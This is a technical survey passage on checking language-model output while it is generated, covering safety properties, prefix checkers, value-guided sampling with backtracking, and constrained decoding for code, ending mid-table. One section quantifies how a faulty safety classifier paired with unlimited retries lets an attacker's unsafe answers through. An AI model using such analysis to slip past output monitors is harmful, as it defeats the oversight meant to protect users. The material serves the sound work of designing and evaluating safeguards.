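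So any checker for this rule that always gives an answer must make mistakes. One checker could run M for a thousand steps and accept the prefix only if M halts by then. It has no misses, but it raises a false alarm on every program that halts later. Another checker could reject only the programs it can prove will run forever, which avoids false alarms but misses programs that run forever without the checker being able to prove it. The rule is not a safety property, since M without strokes is usually unacceptable but can become acceptable when strokes are added. This difficulty can't arise for safety properties, because a test for complete texts is also a test for viability.

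A length limit makes viability decidable for every rule that a program can test on complete texts, because only finitely many continuations remain. It also changes which prefixes are viable. If there is room for 400 strokes, a program that halts after 10,000 steps is now a bad prefix. This case is easy to check, because the checker only has to run M for 400 steps. In general, though, there are far too many continuations to try, and there isn't always a shortcut. For example, it is easy to check the total weight of a packed knapsack, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for deciding whether a half-packed one can still reach an exact weight.

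### Two opposite meanings of "sound"

A checker often can't avoid both errors, so many papers prove that it avoids one of them. They tend to call this soundness, but which error is avoided varies from paper to paper.

Bhat and colleagues call their grammar checker sound because every token it permits after a viable prefix leaves the prefix viable, so it has no misses. Maghera and colleagues use "soundness" for the reverse guarantee, that the checker has no false alarms. Their theorem is that if the solver finds the formulas for a prefix unsatisfiable, no acceptable program begins with that prefix. This would hold even for a checker that accepted everything. Later in the paper, they describe a mode that rejects a prefix whenever the solver returns "unknown", and call it "sound but incomplete". Here they mean that it has no misses, since rejecting those prefixes raises false alarms.

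In both cases, "sound" means that a particular statement is true whenever it is made. For Bhat and colleagues that statement is "this token is fine", while in runtime verification it is the verdict "this run is in violation".

| Work | Term for "no misses" | Term for "no false alarms" |
|---|---|---|
| Bhat and colleagues | sound | complete |
| Ligatti and colleagues | sound | transparent |
| Aceto and colleagues | violation-complete | sound |
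| Maghera and colleagues, theorem on prefixes | (follows only if the solver is perfect) | sound |
| Maghera and colleagues, mode that rejects "unknown" | sound | (not guaranteed) |

A reader who wants to know whether harmful text can get past a "sound" filter therefore has to look up the definition.

### Common requirements put to the test

The cutting test sorts most requirements on a single answer quickly:

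| Requirement | Is an acceptable text still acceptable after any cut? | When a violation becomes certain |
|---|---|---|
| Never contains "555-0142" | Yes | At the last digit |
| At most 100 words | Yes | At the 101st word |
| At least 100 words | No | When the text ends or too little room remains |
| Contains a warning | No | When the text ends or too little room remains |
| Gives a warning before any dose | Yes | At a dose with no warning before it |
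| Refutes every false claim it makes | No | When the text ends or too little room remains |
| Leaves no misleading impression overall | No | Usually when the text ends |

A small change in wording can move a requirement from one group to the other. A ban on a string is a safety property, but a ban on a word is not quite one. If the text so far ends in "kill", it may still continue as "killjoy", so the checker has to wait for the next character.

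If a rule allows the warning anywhere in the answer, an incremental checker has nothing to reject for most of the text. If the rule requires the warning before any dose, the checker can detect a missing warning as soon as the model writes a dose, and the program needs to go back only a few tokens. Schneider notes that a monitor can always enforce a stricter policy than the one it was given, at the risk of forbidding harmless runs. Here the stricter rule would reject an answer that gives the dose in one sentence and an adequate warning in the next.

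A claim that the answer later refutes is harder to judge. Suppose an answer begins, "You can stop taking antibiotics as soon as you feel better." This is dangerous advice on its own, but the next sentence may be, "Many patients believe this, and they are wrong." A checker that rejects the answer after the first sentence has raised a false alarm, because the prefix was viable. The verdict can change again if a third sentence casts doubt on the correction. The clinic could instead require the model to label a false claim as false before stating it. That rule is a safety property, and following it requires little more than a change of word order.

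No such rewording is available for a misleading overall impression. An answer about an operation might accurately describe its success rate, short recovery and satisfied patients but leave out the risk of death. No sentence needs to be retracted, and adding one might correct the impression, so continuing is a better remedy than backtracking. In principle, the prefix becomes bad when too little room remains to correct the impression, but people will disagree about how much room that takes, since a brief remark at the end may not outweigh 400 words of praise.

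### Requirements that concern many answers

Some requirements can't be checked on a single answer, even a complete one. The clinic's assistant might tell a caller that the patient in room 12 has HIV and, in another conversation, tell the same caller that Ms Lee is in room 12. Either answer might be acceptable alone, but together they disclose her diagnosis. The assistant might also grant men's requests for early appointments more often than women's. Each reply may be defensible, with the bias visible only across many replies.

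Schneider defines a security policy as a condition on a whole set of runs. He calls a policy a property only if a set satisfies it exactly when each run does so by itself. For any property, merging two acceptable sets or removing runs from one therefore leaves an acceptable set. Forbidding the disclosure about room 12 is not a property, because two harmless answers become harmful when combined. The rule against bias is not a property either, because removing replies can violate it. If a set of replies treats men and women equally, deleting half of the early appointments for women makes the set biased.

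Schneider uses a removal argument of this kind for information flow, which concerns what an observer can infer about a secret from a system's behaviour. Whether one run reveals something about a variable x depends partly on what observers would have seen in other runs. Ligatti and colleagues add the example of requiring the cryptographic keys chosen over all runs to be evenly distributed, a policy that no single key can violate.

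Clarkson and Schneider later named such requirements hyperproperties. A property is a set of runs, whereas a hyperproperty is the set of all acceptable sets of runs. They also extended the idea of safety to hyperproperties, calling it hypersafety. A hyperproperty is in this class if every violation shows up in a finite set of finite prefixes that no continuation or additional run can fix.

The rule about room 12 is of this type, because two answers are enough to prove a violation and nothing said later can undo it. To enforce the rule, the clinic can log everything the assistant tells a caller and treat the log as one long text. "The log never links Ms Lee to a diagnosis" is then an ordinary safety property of that text, and the program can retract the second answer before sending it. This fails if the caller uses two accounts or asks a different company's model, because then no checker has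 access to both answers.

A rule against bias is not a hypersafety property if later replies can restore the balance. Backtracking doesn't suit such a rule either, because there is no particular reply to take back, and it can make bias worse. Schneider points out that ruling out additional runs never breaks a safety property. However, it can break a rule against bias. If a safety classifier raises more false alarms on replies to women and the program discards those replies, the system will treat men and women differently even if the model did not.

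### When disclosure is a safety property

Whether "the model must not disclose harmful content" is a safety property depends on what counts as a violation. If containing certain information counts, the rule is a safety property, because no later text can undo the violation. An answer that gives Ms Lee's number and then asks the reader to forget it still contains the number. The cutting test gives the same result, since every beginning of a text without the number also lacks it.

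This guarantees a definite point at which the text becomes unacceptable, but that point may come late. In the earlier example, the chemical instructions become recognisable only when they name the product. If the clinic's rule accepts the instructions without the name, the first bad prefix ends with the name, and a user reading along already has the other 300 tokens. A stricter rule would make an earlier prefix bad, but a checker may not be able to recognise the instructions that early.

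Later text can change the verdict if the rule concerns what the answer asserts or endorses. For example, an answer might contain a fraudulent email followed by notes on its warning signs. The notes make the answer acceptable under a rule against approving of fraud, but not under a rule against giving people a usable fraudulent email, because anyone can copy the email without the notes.

Suresh and colleagues treat privacy, toxicity, stereotypes and insecure code as naturally prefix-closed. They are right about private information, but their claim about the other three depends on their definition, under which a text is acceptable only if a test passes on every one of its prefixes. Any requirement defined this way is prefix-closed. An answer that quotes a stereotype to refute it would count as a violation if the test fails on the quotation, though many readers would accept the complete answer.

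The stricter definition makes sense for text that users read as it appears. Schneider forbade a monitor to wait for a repair because the program might stop first, and a reader may also stop, or lose the connection, before a repair arrives. If a requirement A is not a safety property, there are two safety properties to choose from. The larger is V, the set of all viable prefixes, and suits a draft that nobody sees before the final test. The smaller contains only the texts whose every beginning is acceptable, and suits text that the program releases token by token. If A is a safety property, both are equal to A.

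A program that releases text in blocks can combine these two requirements, as an edit automaton does. The text it has released must be acceptable as it stands, but the text it is still holding back only has to be viable. The answer about antibiotics passes if its first two sentences reach the patient together, but not if the first arrives alone.

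## What search costs with a perfect checker and with a faulty one

As in the queens puzzle, a program with a perfect prefix checker never has to undo more than its latest choice. Botta and colleagues calculated how much work this saves in a small example. The vocabulary is 0 and 1, the model picks each with probability 1/2, every text is D tokens long, and the only acceptable text is D zeros.

A program that can check only complete texts has to write whole texts until one is right. Each text takes D calls to the model and succeeds with probability 1/2^D, so the program needs D × 2^D calls on average. A program with a perfect prefix checker can redraw a wrong token at once, so each position takes two draws on average and the whole text takes 2D calls. For D = 20, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

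### A task that stays hard

Botta and colleagues also describe a task that defeats every algorithm without a prefix checker, including those that backtrack. A text of D tokens is acceptable if it contains an even number of ones. The model writes the first D − 1 tokens at random, then picks the last token to make the number of ones odd, unless the first D − 1 tokens match a hidden string, in which case it makes the number even. The task is to produce an acceptable text that the model could have written, and there is exactly one.

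Calling the model on a wrong string of D − 1 tokens reveals only that this string is not the hidden one, and calling it on a shorter string reveals nothing, so the program has to try the strings one by one. Botta and colleagues say this takes at least 2^(D−1) calls, one for each possible hidden string, but it takes that many only when the last guess is the right one. A program that tries the strings in random order needs about half as many on average, which is still about 550 billion calls for D = 41. The model is artificial, but Botta and colleagues think the same obstacle could plausibly arise in practice, because language models often behave unpredictably on long, improbable texts.

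A perfect checker for the even-number rule wouldn't help here. It would accept every string shorter than D tokens, because each can be completed with an even number of ones. But every prefix that departs from the hidden string is a dead end, because this model never writes the token that would complete it acceptably. To be useful here, a checker has to consider both the rule and what the model is likely to write next.

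### When the checker is as hard to build as the answer

The figure of 40 calls leaves out the checker's own computation. Botta and colleagues use the knapsack problem to show why that computation may not be negligible. The problem has D items and a target weight. Each token is 1 to pack an item or 0 to leave it out, and a text is acceptable if the packed items weigh exactly the target. With weights of 3, 5, 6 and 7 and a target of 14, the only acceptable text is 1110.

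Checking a complete text takes a few additions, but finding an acceptable one is NP-hard. A method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for many other problems, including satisfiability. Nobody knows such a method, and one exists only if P = NP. When the weights are small, a program can solve the problem by keeping a table of the totals it can reach, but with large weights the table becomes too big.

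A perfect prefix checker would solve the problem easily. In the example, it rejects "0", because 5, 6 and 7 can't add up to 14, so the first item goes in. It then rejects "10" and "110", which leaves "111", and accepts "1110". This takes at most two checks per item. A perfect checker that always ran quickly would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly, so none exists unless P = NP. Unlike the rule about halting programs, this rule has a correct prefix checker, but the checker may be too slow to be useful.

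A real system has to use a checker that is fast but sometimes wrong, and the search method determines how much damage the checker's errors do.

### Rejecting tokens one at a time distorts the probabilities

Even a perfect prefix checker has a side effect. Suppose a text is three tokens long, must contain at least one 0, and comes from a model that picks 0 and 1 with equal probability. Seven of the eight possible texts are acceptable. Fair sampling, which keeps the model's relative probabilities among the acceptable texts, gives each one a probability of 1/7.

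A program that rejects bad tokens one at a time gives a different result. It never rejects either of the first two tokens, because a 0 can still follow. The model writes "11" with probability 1/4, and the program then forces the last token to be 0.

| Text | Rejecting token by token | Fair sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1/4 | 1/7 |
| 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 | 1/8 each | 1/7 each |

The distortion can be much larger when viable prefixes differ in how likely the model is to complete them acceptably. Suppose a caller asks the clinic's assistant for Ms Lee's number. The model begins with "Sure" 90% of the time, and 99% of those answers give the number. The other 10% of answers begin with "Sorry" and never give it. Only 8% of the acceptable answers therefore begin with "Sure" (0.009 out of 0.109). A program that rejects token by token still begins with "Sure" 90% of the time, because both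 openings are viable, and steers the model away only when it reaches the digits. The resulting answers are awkward if the checker is perfect, and may give the number in words if it is faulty, as in the earlier example.

To sample fairly, the program needs a value function, which gives the expected final score of a text when the model continues from a given prefix. If acceptable texts score 1 and all others score 0, the value is the probability that the model will finish the text acceptably. The program multiplies each possible next token's probability by the value of the prefix it would create, then draws a token in proportion to these products. In the three-token example, "0" has a value of 1 and "1" has a value of 3/4, so the program starts with "1" with probability 3/7. After "1", the values of "10" and "11" are 1 and 1/2, so it adds another "1" with probability 1/3. The text "110" then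 has a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7, as it should.

Exact values can be even harder to compute than viability. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove this in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, even for the simple rule that the text must end at a given length. Their model writes a random true or false value for each of the m variables in a logical formula. If the values make the formula true, the model ends the text immediately. Otherwise, it writes one more token first. The probability that the text ends at the given length is therefore the number of solutions divided by 2^m.

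In the 12-variable meeting formula, every Tuesday plan works and no Monday plan does, so the probability is 1/2. In general, computing this probability requires counting a formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. Finding the model's most probable text is also NP-hard, because each solution gives a text twice as probable as any text without a solution.

A checker can enforce this length rule just by counting tokens. The difficulty comes from the model, whose next token can depend on everything before it. Pachet and Roy note that exact sampling is easy if the rule only fixes the beginning of the text, or if both the model and the rule need only limited memory. Their proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show that the values are hard to compute for any particular chatbot.

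### Small errors that add up

In practice, developers train a network to estimate the values. They let the model finish many texts, score the results, and fit the network to predict the score from the prefix. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong when a program relies on these estimates one token at a time.

In their first example, the model picks a, b or c with equal probability, and a text is acceptable if it contains no c. Fair sampling therefore picks a and b equally often. Suppose the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the latest token is a, and correct otherwise. The program then picks a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%. This hardly matters in a text of ten tokens. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the program writes a about 5,240 times on average, whereas a fair sample almost never contains more than 5,200. The two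 distributions barely overlap, even though no estimate was off by more than 10%. In general, the distance between them grows at least in proportion to the error times the square root of the length, until it reaches a constant.

In the other example, the estimate for each prefix is the true value of the prefix one token shorter. The tokens are 0 and 1, and the score favours ones so that a fair sample contains about 73% of them. When the program compares adding a 0 with adding a 1, both options have the same estimate, so it picks them equally often and writes only 50% ones. A bad token lowers the estimate only after the next token has been added, which is too late for a program that can't go back and remove it.

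Errors do not add up like this if the estimates are consistent, meaning that each prefix's estimate equals the average of its continuations' estimates, weighted by the model's probabilities. Consistent estimates are the exact values for some other scoring rule, so the program samples fairly according to a slightly wrong rule. But the estimates of a network trained to predict scores won't necessarily be consistent.

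### A random walk that goes back

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a remedy called VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), which moves randomly backward and forward through the tree of possible texts. Here p is the model's probability for a token and V is the estimated value.

```
text = empty
repeat T times:
    with probability 1/2: do nothing
    otherwise make one move, with probabilities
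    in proportion to these weights:
        remove the last token:   V(text)
        append token a:          p(a | text) × V(text + a)
if the text is complete: return it
otherwise: start again
```

The walk cannot remove a token from an empty text or add one to a complete text. The idle steps are there to ensure that the walk settles into stable long-run proportions.

With exact values, the weights for all possible next tokens add up to the weight for going back, so the program is equally likely to go forward or back. If the estimates drop from one step to the next, it becomes more likely to go back. In the lagging-estimate example, the program goes back in 65% of its moves when the latest token is a 0 and 41% when it is a 1. It therefore removes zeros more often than ones, using information that arrived too late for the simpler method.

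The walk also samples complete texts in the right proportions even when its estimates for unfinished texts are wrong. A link joins each prefix to every prefix that extends it by one token. In the long run, the program crosses each link equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the model's probability for the longer prefix times that prefix's estimated value. A complete text has only one link, to the prefix one token shorter, so the time the program spends at a complete text is proportional to the model's probability for that text times its final score, as fair sampling requires. Wrong estimates for unfinished texts do change how long the program takes to settle.

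VGB generalises a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They wanted to draw random solutions to problems such as satisfiability, using only estimates of how many solutions remained after some choices had been made. Earlier methods moved only forward and amplified the errors in these estimates. Sinclair and Jerrum's walk sometimes goes back, which lets it draw every solution with almost equal probability even when the estimates are rough. It is the special case of VGB in which all tokens are equally probable and every text scores 0 or 1.

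### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem for VGB assumes that the scores of complete texts are exact and that the estimate for every unfinished text is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Under these assumptions, the number of steps grows roughly as H² × (1 + ε)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the length of the text. After that many steps, the program is at a complete text with a probability of at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), and the distribution of these complete texts is as close to fair sampling as the user chooses. Greater accuracy increases the number of steps by only a logarithmic factor.

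In the proof, Rohatgi and colleagues look for bottlenecks, parts of the tree that the walk has trouble leaving. They show that the walk escapes any such part at a rate of at least 1/(4(1 + ε)²H), and the settling time grows with the inverse square of that rate. If the estimates can be off by a factor of 2, the bound on the number of steps is 16 times higher than for exact values. Since the walk often stops at an unfinished text, the program may have to repeat it about H times, which raises the total to H³. Making the walk stay longer at complete texts brings the total back to H².

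The growth is quadratic because, with exact values, the walk is equally likely to step forward or back, and such a walk needs about H² steps to travel a distance of H. A program that only moves forward would sample perfectly in H steps with exact values, so backtracking helps only when the estimates are wrong.

Unlike chronological backtracking, VGB may go back when nothing has failed and may return to a prefix it has already tried, and if it finds no acceptable text, that does not prove that none exists. However, chronological backtracking is more vulnerable to a faulty checker. If the checker wrongly rejects a prefix, the search misses every solution that begins with it, and if the checker wrongly accepts a prefix, the search may have to try every continuation. VGB only becomes less likely to enter a branch whose value it underestimates, and it can leave an overestimated branch without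 exhausting it. An estimate of exactly zero still closes a branch to VGB, but the theorem excludes that case by requiring every estimate to be within a fixed factor of the true value.

A trained network is unlikely to meet that requirement for every possible prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a second theorem for estimates that are accurate on average over the prefixes of fair samples, without assuming exact final scores. The number of steps rises to about H⁵, and the guarantee weakens. Except for texts that make up a small share of the fair distribution, every text keeps at least a certain fraction of its fair probability, and that fraction shrinks in proportion to the length.

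Accuracy on the texts that the model usually writes is not enough, because the acceptable answers may be ones it rarely writes. Small absolute errors aren't enough either. Suppose exactly one of the 2^100 texts of 100 zeros and ones is acceptable, and the estimate is 0 for every prefix of up to 50 tokens. The largest error is 2^−50, less than a millionth of a billionth, yet the program has to guess the first 50 tokens without any guidance. These results are relevant to safety classifiers, whose error rates are usually measured on a fixed set of test texts. A classifier can have a very low average error rate and still fail on the few acceptable answers to an unusual prompt.

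### Keeping many drafts instead of going back

Writing many drafts at once can also limit the damage from wrong estimates. In sequential Monte Carlo, a program extends N drafts by one token each, weights each draft by how much its estimated value has changed, and then draws the next N drafts in proportion to the weights, so promising drafts tend to be copied and poor ones dropped.

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove a stronger guarantee for this method than the one for VGB, and it requires the estimates to be accurate only on average. The drafts can grow in parallel, so the running time is proportional to H instead of H². The number of drafts needed for a given accuracy still grows with H², so the method finishes sooner but doesn't necessarily use less computation. Even with perfect estimates, it can need at least about √H drafts when one would be enough.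 On mathematics problems, Golowich and colleagues found that worse estimates often went with more correct answers, so the theory doesn't yet predict how well these methods perform on real tasks.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, show how accurate the estimates must be from one step to the next. They define the error as the difference between the estimate for a prefix and the average over its continuations. If this error is at most about 1/T in a text of T steps, the computation needed for sequential Monte Carlo grows only polynomially with length. They prove that with no guidance, or with poor enough estimates, the computation can grow exponentially for any method. The 1/T threshold makes sense because T errors of that size multiply to at most (1 + 1/T)^T, which is always less than 2.72. The total error therefore stays within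 a constant factor, as the main theorem for VGB requires.

Ordinary sequential Monte Carlo can't recover a draft once it has dropped it. *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes a single wrong score permanent. Its programs keep old prefixes as plain text and sometimes return to one. If each round adds N prefixes, the pool holds at most about N × t of them after t rounds, far fewer than the full tree. One of the methods picks the best prefixes from a random part of the pool, because picking the highest scores from the whole pool keeps selecting the prefixes that were selected earlier.

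### Retrying until the checker accepts

All these methods can reduce the harm from errors in checking unfinished text, but none corrects a final check that accepts unsafe answers. Retrying can make these unsafe answers more common among the answers that users receive.

Suppose a program writes a complete draft, checks it, and starts afresh after each rejection until the checker accepts one. Let u be the share of unsafe drafts for a given prompt, m the miss rate (the share of unsafe drafts that the checker accepts), and f the false-alarm rate (the share of safe drafts that it rejects). A draft is both unsafe and accepted with probability um, and both safe and accepted with probability (1 − u)(1 − f). The unsafe share of the accepted answers is therefore

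um / (um + (1 − u)(1 − f)).

With a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, this gives:

| Unsafe share of drafts | Unsafe share of accepted answers | Average number of drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.9 |
| 90% | 31% | 7.0 |
| 99% | 83% | 16.9 |

The checker divides the odds of an unsafe answer by (1 − f)/m, which is 19.6 here. That is plenty for an ordinary prompt, but if an attacker finds a prompt with odds of 99 to 1, the odds after checking are still about 5 to 1. Keeping the unsafe share of accepted answers below 1% for that prompt would require a miss rate of about 1 in 10,000.

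If the program refused after the first rejection, the same attacker would get an unsafe answer only 5% of the time. Allowing up to five drafts before refusing raises this to 22%, and allowing unlimited drafts raises it to 83%. A better search method doesn't help, because sampling fairly from the texts that the faulty final check accepts gives the same proportions as retrying without limit, so VGB would also approach 83% with this check.

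The formula assumes that drafts are independent and error rates stay the same from one draft to the next. Real errors may be more correlated. Suppose the checker misses every unsafe draft on 5% of prompts and none on the rest. Its overall miss rate is still 5%, but at u = 0.99 unlimited retries now yield an unsafe answer on only about 5% of prompts, because on the others the program retries until it has a safe draft. Measuring the miss rate on one draft per prompt can't distinguish this checker from one that misses 5% of unsafe drafts on every prompt.

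The rates also apply to whole drafts, not single checks. A checker that ran after each of 100 tokens, with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm each time, would interrupt 87% of safe drafts. The real figure would be lower because the verdicts on neighbouring prefixes are usually similar.

Backtracking also breaks the assumption of independence, because each new attempt keeps part of the old one. In the example with Ms Lee's number, 89% of all complete drafts are unsafe, but the figure is 99% for drafts that begin with "Sure". The formula gives an unsafe share of 29% if the program starts from nothing after each rejection, and 83% if it keeps "Sure" and rewrites only the rest.

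## Experiments with exact checkers on code and structured text

Programming languages have complete written rules, which makes code the easiest kind of text to check while a model is still writing it. The usual method is constrained decoding. At each step, the program sets the probability of any token that would make the prefix bad to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and samples from them. If the checker has no misses, the program in theory never has to retract a token. But this masking distorts the model's probabilities and can leave the model with no sensible way to continue.

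### From database queries to typed programs

*PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) applied this method to models that translate questions into SQL, a database query language. Without the checker, 12% of the largest model's queries failed to run. With it, 2% were unusable, and the average time per query rose from 2.5 to 3.1 seconds.

SQL names the columns of a table before the table itself, so some mistakes show up late. Asked for makers and models of cars, one language model wrote "select maker, model from car_makers", but the table car_makers has no column called "model". The checker can reject this query only after the part that names the tables, because until then a suitable table could still follow. PICARD writes several drafts side by side and drops the ones that fail, rather than backtracking. With a single draft, the checker helped only modestly. The 2% of queries that were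 unusable were cases in which the program ran out of drafts without finding a valid one.

A grammar catches only a small share of the mistakes in ordinary code. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that 94% of the compilation errors in their models' TypeScript programs were type errors, such as giving a number to a function that expects text. Their checker therefore tracks types too. Suppose a model has written "parseInt(num", where num is a number and parseInt needs a string. A compiler can't check this fragment because it works on complete programs. Their checker searches for operations that turn a number into a string and finds ".toString()", so it accepts the prefix. It rejects the continuation ", 10)", which would pass num without converting it.

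On two collections of programming problems, this reduced the number of programs that failed to compile by 75% and 52%. These figures slightly overstate the checker's benefit, because Mündler and colleagues used it only to redo programs that had failed to compile without it, so its false alarms couldn't affect programs that already compiled. The share of programs that passed their tests rose much less, by 3.5% in relative terms for programs written from scratch.

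Mündler and colleagues drew each token before checking it, and the checker seldom rejected one. With one small model, the first draw passed 99.4% of the time. Checking raised the median time per program by 39% on one collection and 52% on the other. When they instead checked the whole vocabulary at every step, every problem exceeded the five-minute limit.

The remaining failures are more relevant to backtracking. The guarantee covers only programs that the model finishes, and sometimes the model doesn't finish after a correction. In one case, CodeLlama 34B tried to call ".sort" on a number. The checker blocked this, so the model wrote ".toString" instead and then kept adding string operations without ever ending the line.

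### Running out of room

*Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) lists type-constrained generation among the methods that keep every prefix viable but don't ensure that the text ends within a length limit. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, measured how often this left graphs unfinished in a program that turns English sentences into graphs of their meaning. In the graph notation, "Patient +2" refers to a concept two places further on, so the text can't end until the model has written at least two more concepts. With a limit of 68 tokens, ordinary masking left 74 of 1,132 graphs unfinished.

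Zhang compared two remedies. In the first, the program rolls back to the latest prefix for which it can construct a short, verified ending, and adds that ending. This retracted 567 tokens across 99 graphs, and up to 23 in a single graph. In the second, the program keeps a verified ending in reserve from the start. It follows the model's preferred token only if it can verify an ending from there too, and otherwise takes the next token of the reserved ending. This is a more flexible version of keeping seven tokens free for the clinic's emergency number.

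Both methods finished every graph and had almost the same accuracy score, 91.3 out of 100, compared with 86.3 for masking alone. Backtracking therefore adds little when a program can construct an acceptable ending from any viable prefix. The reserve also protects against failed searches for endings. When Zhang withheld 75% of the new endings, a version that needed a new ending at every step finished 344 of the 1,132 graphs, while the version with a reserve finished them all.

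### A grammar checker with a machine-checked proof

All these results depend on the checker being correct, and fast checkers are easy to get wrong. A model's tokens don't line up with the units of a grammar. The token ")+" contains two units, while a long number is one unit that may take several tokens. Testing every token from scratch at each step would be too slow, so designers prepare tables in advance and sometimes make mistakes in them. Bhat and colleagues report that some published checkers block tokens they should allow, while others let through text that breaks the grammar or never finish preparing their tables.

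In November 2026, they published a proof for one such checker, GreatGramma. For each state of the parser, it works out in advance which tokens are always fine and which never are. During generation, it has to test only those that depend on the brackets still open. Bhat and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They showed that after any viable prefix, the checker allows a token exactly when the longer prefix is still viable, and allows the model to stop exactly when the text is a complete text of the grammar. It therefore has no misses and no false alarms, provided that four assumptions hold:

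- Every single character is also a token.
- No unit of the grammar is empty.
- The machines that read the text have no states from which acceptance is impossible.
- Some whitespace character always ends the unit before it and has no other effect on the meaning.

The last assumption matters most because it lets the checker summarise infinitely many possible continuations in a finite table. That assumption may not hold for languages such as Python, where indentation affects meaning.

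The work also exposed a bug in the published design. To allow an empty text, the design let the model stop whenever the reading machine was in its starting state, but the machine can return to that state in the middle of a grammar unit. For example, if a unit can be "a", "aba", "ababa" and so on, the machine returns to its starting state after "ab", so the model could stop there. Bhat and colleagues corrected this by adding a separate starting state.

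The proof takes the reading machines as given and doesn't show that they match a written grammar. To extend the guarantee to a new grammar, someone must prove the assumptions for it, as Bhat and colleagues did for a simple version of JSON, a common data format. They wrote one of the verified searches for clarity rather than speed, so it can take exponential time. The theorem also allows continuations of any length, so it doesn't ensure that the model finishes within a length limit. It covers only form, so if a user asks for the weather in Rome, an answer that names Paris in the correct format passes.

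### Searching the syntax trees that a prefix could become

*ChopChop* describes a tool for checking rules that a grammar can't express. The user supplies a grammar and one or more functions called pruners. A syntax tree is a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together, and the tool works out the set of all syntax trees that could result from continuing the prefix. The pruners remove trees that break the rules, and the tool accepts the prefix if any tree is left.

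Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written "1+2". The tool rejects "+" as the next token, because that would end the second number at 2, which is even. It accepts another "2", because the text could still become "1+221". There are infinitely many such sums, but the tool can store them all in a short definition that refers to itself: a sum is either a number or a sum followed by "+" and a number.

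The tool tests every complete program before returning it, so its output always obeys the rule even if a pruner misses some bad prefixes. If the pruners raise no false alarms, every valid program the model could have written by ordinary sampling is at least as likely as before. No checker can judge every prefix correctly for TypeScript's types, so the researchers chose a pruner that misses some bad prefixes but raises no false alarms within the part of the language it covers.

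They tested it on 72 TypeScript tasks at five temperatures, which gives 360 runs per model. A run succeeded if the program compiled:

| Checker | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeLlama-7B | CodeLlama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 214 | 308 | 259 |
| Grammar only | 126 | 289 | 236 |
| Grammar and types | 274 | 339 | 319 |
| Mündler and colleagues | 337 | 351 | 347 |

Checking only the grammar made the results worse. The tool's grammar covers a small part of TypeScript, so it blocked many programs that would have compiled. The checker from Mündler and colleagues covers more of the language and did best.

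The gains were larger when models had to rewrite a formula as an equivalent one in a small invented language. When prompted for clearly marked code, the models succeeded in 26 of 150 runs without a checker, 39 with a grammar checker and 124 with a checker for the full rule. On the TypeScript tasks, checking added between 64 and 204 milliseconds per token, compared with the 81 milliseconds CodeLlama-13B took to produce a token without it.

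When the tool rejects a token, it goes back one step and draws again without that token. This is enough for most mistakes, but not for the conflict in one program that CodeLlama-7B wrote with only the grammar enforced. The program declares a variable "divisors" with the word "const", which forbids later changes, and then reduces it by 1 on each pass through a loop. The type pruner would block the change inside the loop but not the declaration, because the program could still have become valid at that point. According to *ChopChop*, a model in such a conflict usually can't recover. At best, it fills the space with blanks or comments, and at worst it writes ever more deeply nested arithmetic until time runs out.

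The prefix is still viable here but a dead end for the model. Replacing "const" with "let" several lines earlier would solve the problem, but a program that backtracks one token at a time is unlikely to get that far. AdapTrack, another system for code, adds backtracking to constrained decoding.

### Asking a solver about half-written C

The checkers described so far check form and types. AGDecode, which Maghera and colleagues published in October 2026, also analyzes what a program will do when it runs. It represents an unfinished program as a syntax tree with holes, each labeled with the kind of code that must fill it, such as an expression or a list of statements.

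In a toy language, a model has written "str foo =", the start of a declaration of a text variable. The hole after the equals sign could become a string, a number, a variable or a sum. If the model continues with the string "bar", the hole can only become that string or a sum that starts with it. The language doesn't allow strings to be added, but the string alone is still a valid option, so the prefix is viable.

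For C, each part of the tree also carries facts about the values of variables and the conditions that hold when the program reaches that part. Inside a hole, these facts are unknowns. Now consider the half-written program mentioned earlier:

```
void foo(int num) {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    *x = 16 / num;
```

The second line requests memory and stores its address in x. If no memory is available, x gets the value NULL, which isn't a usable address. The third line divides 16 by num and writes the result to that address. Under AGDecode's rules, a divisor must not be zero, and the address in a pointer (a variable that holds an address) must not be NULL. The system turns the tree and the rules into logical formulas and uses an automatic solver to determine whether the holes can be filled so that no input leads to an error.

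Here the solver finds two ways for the program to fail, one with num equal to 0 and one with x equal to NULL. No later code can prevent either failure, so the prefix is bad. If the model had written "if (x == NULL || num == 0) return;" before the third line, the function would return before the division in both cases, so the prefix would pass.

The solver may also run out of time, in which case the answer is "unknown". Maghera and colleagues describe three ways of treating this:

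| Mode | Treatment of "unknown" | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Assumes that it never happens | No misses and no false alarms, but only in theory |
| Conservative | Rejects the token | False alarms but no misses |
| Speculative | Accepts the token and relies on a later check | Possible misses until a later check succeeds |

The speculative mode works because every check covers the whole prefix. If the solver times out on five tokens and then finds the sixth prefix valid, that one result clears all six tokens.

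### What happened on 77 C tasks

Maghera and colleagues tested the speculative mode with CodeLlama-13B on 77 programming tasks that involve memory and pointers. They prompted the model to check every pointer it received before using it. The system checked for null pointers, division by zero and variables without a value, with a limit of five seconds per solver check.

| Temperature | Checks | Invalid | Valid | Timed out | Median time if invalid | Median time if valid |
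|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
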